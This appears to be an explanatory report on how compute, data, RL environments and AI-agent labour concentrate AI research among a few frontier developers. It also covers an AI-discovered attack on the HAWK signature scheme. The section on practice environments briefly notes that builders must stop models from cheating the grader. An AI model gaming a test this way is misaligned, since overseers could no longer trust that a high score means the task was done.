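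Epoch AI separately estimates the chips each developer was using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025, including chips it rents or receives from its parent company. The last column shows how long each fleet would take to complete the example training run at 35% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10 days |
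| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 11 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 14 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 17 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 27 days |

The times only indicate scale, because no developer could stop serving its customers and devote all its chips, which are spread over many sites, to one run. Even the smallest of these fleets is more than 500 times the size of Harvard's cluster.

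The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but many were still in transit or awaiting installation. If installation lags sales by three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. With a six-month lag, only 12 million were running and the developers' share would be about half, or slightly less, because a longer lag would also reduce the estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models, and work on images, biology and robotics.

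Google is the clearest example of why the two measures differ. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, yet its laboratory may have had less to work with than OpenAI, which owned almost none. About half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Some of the rest runs search and advertising. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total. Both assumptions involve much guesswork, so the range in the table is wide. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because its systems for choosing posts and advertisements also need many GPUs.

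Frontier developers can rent chips from other companies. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre built for xAI and equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, along with part of its successor. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. It gained this compute within months, which would have been impossible if it had needed to build the data centre first.

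Renting has its own risks. As Forlini reports, Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from its use of their machines. All three are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic is therefore arranging its own data centres, with partners that provide the land, power and buildings, and has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion before interest. These arrangements would give it more control over its chips, but only a company with credit on that scale can make them.

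### Estimating OpenAI's chips from its electricity

OpenAI has not published a count of its GPUs, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on the electrical capacity the company has disclosed, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The first difficulty is that a gigawatt could mean the power available to the computing equipment or the larger amount that the whole site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. Under the second, it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's number. Its central estimate is 1,950 megawatts for the equipment, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

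An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The amount of computing OpenAI could run on 1,950 megawatts therefore depends heavily on its mix of old and new chips. That power would support 1.3 million H100s if OpenAI had only those, or the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s if it had only GB200s.

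Epoch AI does not know OpenAI's mix of chips, so it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It then repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain quantities and calculates a total each time. The median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and 90% of results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

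Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. It estimated the rate of spending OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025 and divided by plausible hourly prices, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Because electricity and spending are different kinds of evidence, the agreement between the two estimates makes a large error less likely. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power method gives 384,000.

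The model varies the installation delay but assumes that OpenAI received the same mix of chips as Nvidia's average customer, an assumption that is hard to check. If OpenAI got the newest chips early, as a very large buyer might, then 1.74 million is too low.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because the main source for its electrical capacity is a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic has about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips from Amazon and Google could explain the difference. The memo could also be wrong, so Epoch AI gives its estimate for Anthropic a wider range.

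### Why the leading labs' share may grow

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of working AI compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

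Later figures also suggest that the two companies' share of computing capacity is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while spending at the two companies is growing three- to fourfold. Their compute is growing more slowly than their spending if they are paying higher prices, as Anthropic is for its short-term capacity. They would still gain share unless prices had risen enough to cancel out the difference.

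Two companies cannot use more chips than the world has, so as they approach that limit, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from there would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Growth at that pace is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

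Other researchers could be affected well before the ceiling is reached. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. At the higher price, a research group that rents GPUs on a fixed grant can run fewer experiments. Groups that own their chips avoid the increase until they need to replace them.

### What universities have

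In a 2023 survey of researchers who work on language, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their hardware, then measured what such machines could do. Four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so better settings reduced the total GPU-time by almost two-thirds. Their survey is too small to represent universities, but the measurements show that academics can train more than people often suppose.

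Eight fast GPUs can support useful research. By the cost formula, a single H100 takes 33 days to perform 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the point where models begin to score above chance on Marin's benchmarks. Eight H100s take about four days, so a group could compare ten versions of a method at that scale in six weeks. A single A100, an older chip about a third as fast, would need more than three months for one version. Many academic questions don't require training runs this large, but for those that do, having eight GPUs instead of one can determine whether a doctoral student is able to finish the comparison.

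Harvard has far more computing power than the typical university. Its Kempner Institute began with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan. A Yale task force reported that $150 million of the gift was for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. One of the best academic clusters therefore depends largely on a fortune made at Meta, one of the hyperscalers. Kempner more than doubled the cluster in an expansion announced in March 2026.

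Kempner's standard rules limit each user to 16 of the cluster's GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. On 16 H100s, a researcher could train a ten-billion-parameter model on the Chinchilla recipe in about 25 days. Repeating Chinchilla would take nearly seven months on 96 H100s. The whole cluster could do it in 17 days if it consisted of H100s, and renting the same GPU-hours would cost just under $1 million. A rich university can therefore reproduce a leading result from 2022 if its other researchers wait to use the cluster, but it cannot match a run like Grok 4's.

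Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of roughly the same size, open to researchers across the university. The Harvard Crimson attributes the figure to Bernardo Sabatini, Kempner's co-director, and a second person who confirmed that a similar sum had come up in discussions. Neither described it as final. The money would come from a $50 million central research fund, and Sabatini estimates that the new cluster could roughly double Harvard's AI computing capacity.

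For as many GPUs as Kempner has, the $25 million budget comes to about $22,000 each. Renting that many at $2 per GPU-hour would use up the budget in 15 months, so buying costs less, before electricity and staff, if researchers keep the chips busy for longer than that. Sabatini calls demand at Harvard "essentially infinite", which suggests that they would. The sum is large for a university, but Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than six hours at its third-quarter rate.

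More chips would also let Harvard attempt different kinds of projects. Sabatini expects a larger shared cluster to let researchers use a significant number of GPUs for months at a time, which few academics can do now. National research computers are another way to get large allocations. But most university groups are still limited in practice to the handful of GPUs they can use without asking anyone else.

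## Data as a second cost

Limited access to data can concentrate research even where chips are plentiful. If a government gave a university as many chips as OpenAI uses, the university would still lack much of the data OpenAI trains on. H100s are interchangeable, and anyone with the money can rent one by the hour, but a collection of data often has a single owner, who may refuse to sell it or may sell it to only one buyer. Other data exists only because customers use a company's products.

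### How training sets have grown

Training sets have grown much larger since GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and that Alibaba enlarged its training set from 7 trillion to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the larger of its two newest models on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as GPT-3.

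These counts are only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. Motif Technologies trained a model on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), estimates that other developers' software would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion. The totals can also include much text generated by other models.

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set size for several of their largest models. Outsiders therefore have to infer frontier practice from open-weight models, and they cannot tell whether a closed model improved because of a new method or because of more data.

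### Public web text

Most pre-training text comes from the public web, which programs called crawlers copy page by page. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives its copies away, so a doctoral student can start from the same raw pages as many companies.

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers they want to keep out. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, points out that the file's designers did not have AI in mind. But publishers now use it against AI companies, and the number that block AI crawlers has risen significantly, according to Brookings, especially among the high-quality sites that matter most in many training sets.

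Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 8,419 of these files and found five rules blocking GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler, for every rule allowing it. For Common Crawl's crawler, the ratio was twelve to one. These ratios don't show what share of all websites block any crawler, but the difference between them disadvantages universities, because a block on Common Crawl keeps a site's new pages out of an archive that academics share. A large company can run its own crawler, keep its older copies and pay for a licence.

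Compliance with robots.txt is also uneven. American courts have treated it as a request, according to Financier Worldwide's *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web*, while developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must obey it. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after publicly claiming to have stopped, PPC Land reports. Under guidelines on European privacy law issued in 2026, private organisations that scrape personal data for training must pass a three-part legal test and publish detailed notices, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A large company can assign lawyers to handle these rules and disputes, while a start-up may find it easier not to use the data.

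### Licences and lawsuits

Some publishers sell access to their text. By September 2026 Rob Kelly, who tracks these agreements, had logged 99 of them, but The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the deals. Several recent ones cover articles that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. Yahoo's collective licence pays publishers partly according to how much of their content its answers use (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). Apple has offered more than 20 news organisations a partnership for its Siri assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Such deals make a product more expensive to run, but they do much less to keep other researchers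 from training a model.

The sums are mostly secret. Apple's terms are undisclosed. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) lists a Belgian news report that puts a confidential deal between Google and the newspaper group Mediahuis at €40 million. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay a news publisher until November 2026, when it reached an agreement with the Associated Press.

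The largest known payment came from a lawsuit. According to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), a federal judge approved a settlement in July 2026 in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. An earlier judge in the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions from pirate websites, so Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books. Under that ruling, a developer that acquires its copies lawfully may train on them, though other courts may disagree. Dozens of AI copyright cases are still open, and some authors who rejected the settlement are suing Anthropic separately, according to Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement*.

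The $1.5 billion is about what Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks at its third-quarter rate. The same bill would probably have put most start-ups out of business, and no university research group could have paid it. Legal uncertainty therefore favours companies with enough money to survive a mistake about the law.

### Expert work and practice environments

For reinforcement learning, developers buy or build practice environments, which supply problems and score the model's attempts. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program where the model must make a table of revenue by region, which software then compares with a correct one. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at frontier developers, younger AI companies and start-ups that sell environments. Their figures are these people's recollections, but several of the figures agree.

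| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

More than 35 companies sell reinforcement learning environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, according to SemiAnalysis. At the typical price, those websites cost several million dollars in total. The people who write the tasks have also become more expensive. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the supplier Mercor describes a move from low-skilled crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers.

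A university could afford a few hundred ordinary tasks, but it could rarely afford to use them as companies do. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. The compute for one task then costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize, which sells tasks, uses this figure to argue that laboratories should pay more for good ones. A company that generates tokens more cheaply would spend less. Still, the compute for a task can easily cost more than the task itself, so cheap data alone would not put a group with few GPUs on an equal footing.

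Total spending supports the same conclusion. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2026, about $19 billion.

Environments also become less useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task if it fails every attempt or passes every one, and one researcher suggested dropping tasks once the model passes about 70% of the time. Frontier developers must therefore keep buying harder tasks. Tasks that are too easy for a frontier model may still suit a weaker one, so second-hand environments could help researchers who are further behind, if the owners released them.

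Mathematics is the cheapest subject to build environments for, and so convenient for academics, because a problem with a checkable answer needs no simulated software. But one founder told Barber and Denain that skill in mathematics transfers poorly to other work, and demand is moving towards office tasks. For those, somebody has to build the software and stop the model from cheating the grader. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, staff at Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, describe the company's public hub for sharing environments. A hub can spread the cost of writing tasks, but it cannot easily supply the experts who check that a high score means the model did the job.

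### Records of use

A company with many users sees what people ask for, which answers they reject and where its model fails. It can turn those failures into new practice tasks for the model. Barber and Denain name Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as a company that can do this, but they do not measure how much it improves a model. Outsiders cannot measure the improvement without the company's usage records, so any estimate of this advantage is a guess.

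The Cursor example suggests that access to such data depends more on having customers than on having chips. A company with a popular product and a modest GPU budget may know more about how programmers use AI than a laboratory with far more compute. University researchers usually have neither a popular product nor customers.

### Synthetic text

Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers believe developers have exhausted the available high-quality human text, and cites Epoch AI projections that the supply will run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope to fill the gap with synthetic data, which AI systems generate. If this worked without limit, anyone with enough chips could produce data, and the cost of data would largely become part of the cost of computing.

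In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to test how well synthetic data works. They compared ordinary web pages with pages rewritten by a model and with model-written textbook chapters. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on the originals, and training on the textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. But when data was plentiful, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than the original pages alone.

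Some of that gain may have come from cleaner text, since the original pages were unfiltered and one of the rewriting prompts asked for clear, well-structured English. The speed-up over carefully filtered text could be smaller. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models, which makes the result harder to extend to frontier models.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) starts with only 200 million real tokens and finds that a small model's loss falls as the amount of synthetic text increases. This is useful evidence for fields with little written material, but DeepSeek's larger model trained on 165,000 times as many tokens. Stanford HAI concludes that there is no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pre-training, though it finds better support for using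 synthetic data in post-training.

Companies already use enormous amounts of synthetic text. The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's open-weight model Trinity Large, mostly by rephrasing selected web pages (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). Kang and colleagues found that a generator of about 8 billion parameters was large enough. At two FLOP per parameter per token, such a generator would need about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens, not counting the computation needed to process the source pages. This is a tenth of the computation used to pre-train Trinity Large, so a company able to train the model can afford to generate the text, but eight H100s working at a tenth of their rated speed would need five years to do so.

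### What open datasets can replace

Anyone can download FineWeb, a filtered selection from Common Crawl with about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published the 3-trillion-token Dolma dataset and trained its Olmo models on successive versions of it. Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, while the four closed models in Stanford HAI's chart scored between 91.3% and 95.7%. Stanford HAI generously calls the results comparable, but the Olmo model has only 32 billion parameters, while Grok 4, one of the four, has about 3 trillion. Stanford HAI credits much of Olmo's performance to removing duplicates and choosing text carefully.

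*Motif 3* is stronger evidence that public data can support a large model. About 70% of the model's training text came from collections that Nvidia had published, and most of the rest was data that Motif Technologies had collected and processed itself. The model is competitive with leading open-weight models in Motif's own tests. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give data away, since it sells the chips that people use to train models.

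FineWeb contains copyrighted pages, so people who download it may still lack the right to use them. The Common Pile avoids this problem by including only public-domain and openly licensed text. Its developers used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, which performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at that size. However, the collection holds 8 terabytes of text, or less than 2 trillion tokens, and those Llama models date from 2023. None of the three datasets includes private user records or expert-built environments.

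### Whether data can stand in for compute

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) states that compute is no longer the main bottleneck for language models. That may be true for a company with a million GPUs, since extra compute cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from finite data, but compute is still the main bottleneck for most universities. Motif 3's pre-training took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. A group with eight H100s could get most of the text for free but would need 11 years to train on it.

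Good data can replace some compute, because a model trained on well-chosen text needs less training to reach a given level of performance. But finding out which text to choose also takes compute. Kang and colleagues used more than 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 17 months on eight GPUs. A company can apply their published results to a much larger model, so in pre-training, open data narrows the gap with the companies that have the most compute but leaves them ahead. After pre-training, data is more likely to widen the gap, because those companies can also pay for exclusive tasks, and most of them have users to learn from.

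## How more computing power becomes a research advantage

A new method gets into a frontier model only after it has passed trials at several model sizes, and each trial costs more than the last. A researcher who thinks of a better way to adjust the parameters, for example, first trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison on larger models to see whether the benefit holds, shrinks or grows. A method that still helps at larger sizes goes into the final training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that someone must also write the performance tests, build the software to run the method at scale and catch the bugs, and that a failure at any step can delay the rest.

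The cost formula shows where a small budget stops this process. The table assumes two training runs per comparison, H100s at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, and model sizes that follow the Chinchilla recipe.

| Compute per run | Model size | Rental cost of one comparison | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.3 billion parameters | about $30 | 2 hours |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 3 billion | $3,200 | 8 days |
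| 10²³ FLOP | 29 billion | $320,000 | 2.3 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 billion | $32 million | 230 years |

A university group with eight H100s cannot train models much larger than three billion parameters. It can publish its early results and hope that a richer group continues the trials, but a company with the same results can start the next comparison the same day. Failed trials cost as much as successful ones, so the company also pays to learn which promising methods don't work.

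### What the rest of the R&D budget buys

Companies spend far more on this process than on the final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| | R&D compute spending | Period | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
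|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | $189 million |

For the Chinese companies, the researchers estimated the FLOP behind each model released about three months after the spending, then converted it to dollars with the cost formula. They did not know the utilisation or the rental price, so they drew plausible values at random 50,000 times. The most uncertain estimate is for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, whose final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, since the company's total still includes the research on Hailuo.

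The OpenAI figure rests on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming one year would raise the final runs' share to 12%, and assuming three would lower it to 8%. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even if every input were at the top of its range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The exact percentages are therefore much less certain than the finding that final runs take a minority of the money.

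These figures are shares of spending. The shares of computation are probably less lopsided, because GPUs sit idle more often during experiments while people fix failed jobs.

The remaining money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never release. Nobody has published the breakdown, but the totals show how many large experiments a company could afford. OpenAI's $4.5 billion would have covered about 14,000 comparisons of 29-billion-parameter models, and MiniMax's $109 million about 340. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need relatively fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but only MiniMax's share fits that pattern.

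Others cannot always copy what works. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company might keep its innovations secret, or find ones that work only with its own combination of models and hardware, either of which would slow progress elsewhere.

### Whether good ideas need scale

Many of the methods used in today's models took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and adds up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s could repeat them in four hours. The experiments for AdamW, a later version of the Adam optimiser, took less than half as much compute.

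A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors only had to show that the software ran faster, not train a better model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many GPUs, was developed on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

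Barnett's method underestimates the computing power used to invent new techniques. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts, and Strubell's parser project shows how much computing those can take. It often misses the later, larger trials that persuade a developer to adopt a technique. It also leaves out post-training and anything that closed laboratories don't publish. However, it may overstate how much computing power was needed, since researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less.

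The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, FLOP per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than chips became cheaper, so the typical bill roughly doubled every year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy eight H100s for more than 11 years. But researchers with more GPUs tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to, and Barnett thinks this explains at least part of the growth.

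A method that costs little to invent may still benefit large developers most. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given language-model performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, a leading design for language models before the Transformer, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for methods they did not test, the total reduction was less than 100-fold.

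They found most of the missing progress by training models of several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending both curves to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they calculated

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and data gave 3.7-fold, and improvements that help equally at every scale gave 2.6-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the total gain is only about twentyfold. A developer with little computing power therefore got much less out of the same decade of published ideas.

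The 3,400 figure is far less certain than the small-scale measurements. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and a model of that size takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on the Chinchilla recipe. The 2023 estimate therefore extrapolates the curves roughly 100,000-fold, and even a 300-fold extrapolation can produce large errors in estimated compute. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap.

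Small experiments can identify the better method even when its benefit varies with scale. The Transformer was already well ahead at the easy target, so a group with one GPU would have chosen the right design but underestimated how much it would matter. Chinchilla's correction would have been harder to find with little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the old and new ways of dividing a budget are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's group tested and diverge only above them. The reversals that Khatri and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning are a clearer case of small trials misleading researchers. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, which would lead a group with little computing power to reject them, but they don't identify any.

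The pattern may also have a historical cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scale because the field was scaling up and they were looking for such methods. If so, researchers who looked as hard for methods that help small models might find more of them.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A clever researcher can save computing time by designing a better experiment or dropping a bad idea early. How far this goes determines how much a shortage of chips matters. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. A common one is

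F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the research effort, K the research compute, L the researchers' work, and γ the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the whole project. (At exactly 0 or 1 the formula takes a limiting form.)

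Suppose a university and a company have the same number of equally good researchers, and the two inputs have equal weight. The table shows the university's research effort as a share of the company's.

| σ | With a tenth of the compute | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 46% | 33% |
| 1 | 32% | 3% |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10% | 0.1% |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of σ, which are close to the values in the top and bottom rows. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and σ can be estimated from the size of the shift. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave a σ estimate of 2.58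 (standard error 0.34).

Their other model starts from the idea that an experiment has to grow with the models it is meant to improve. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute can pay for:

E = x × (research compute ÷ frontier training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still be informative enough. If a thousandth of the frontier's compute is enough, x is 1,000. Models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries did. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if their researchers could not do without experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

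Accounting for the size of frontier models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first model were correct. That is some reason to prefer the second model, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model fits almost perfectly.

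Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs that year. An error in the level would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did, and the estimates include only 27 observations from four companies, which is not enough to tell.

For a small group, the share of a frontier run's compute that a trial needs to be informative (x) matters as much as how easily researchers can substitute for compute (σ). A frontier run the size of Grok 4's uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an informative trial needs a thousandth of that, it would take eight H100s nearly six years. If it needs a millionth, it would take them two days. Better ways of predicting large results from small runs would therefore help universities even if compute and researchers were perfect complements.

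### AI agents as research labour

Until recently, a laboratory could add research labour only by hiring people. It can now also run AI agents, which write code, start experiments and analyse the results with limited supervision. Laboratories can therefore use computing power to add labour as well as to run experiments.

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. At the prices outside customers pay, the median member of the organisation used more than $600 of agent work a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million over the same period. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, but a university would normally pay the listed price for the same amount of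 work.

Epoch AI found in October that this usage had recently been doubling about every month. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted that the median stayed near $150 a day from June into July and then climbed steeply. He guessed that OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers got access less than two months before the public did.

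Greater use of agents does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown.

OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on research as agents remove other limits. That month, after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs, which suggests that researchers already had other uses for them and that compute was already a limit.

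### The attack on HAWK

The price of this labour is clearest in a case from cryptography. HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general release, found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and would have cost about $100,000 at customer prices. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the day after Anthropic published.

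Several agents worked in parallel, using mathematical software and the published literature. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and both accepted it after exchanging messages. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. They mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

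The $100,000 is close to the low estimate for developing Strubell's parser, so a well-funded university group could pay it, but it doesn't include much of the human work. The attack on HAWK was easy to check because it runs from start to finish on a computer. The model also took a week to produce an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

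Outsiders were getting results with models they could rent. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, tested a June 2026 paper that proposed a different and much faster attack on HAWK. The test took him two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026). One step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version but failed in all 51 attempts when the size doubled, which pointed to a faulty assumption in the paper.

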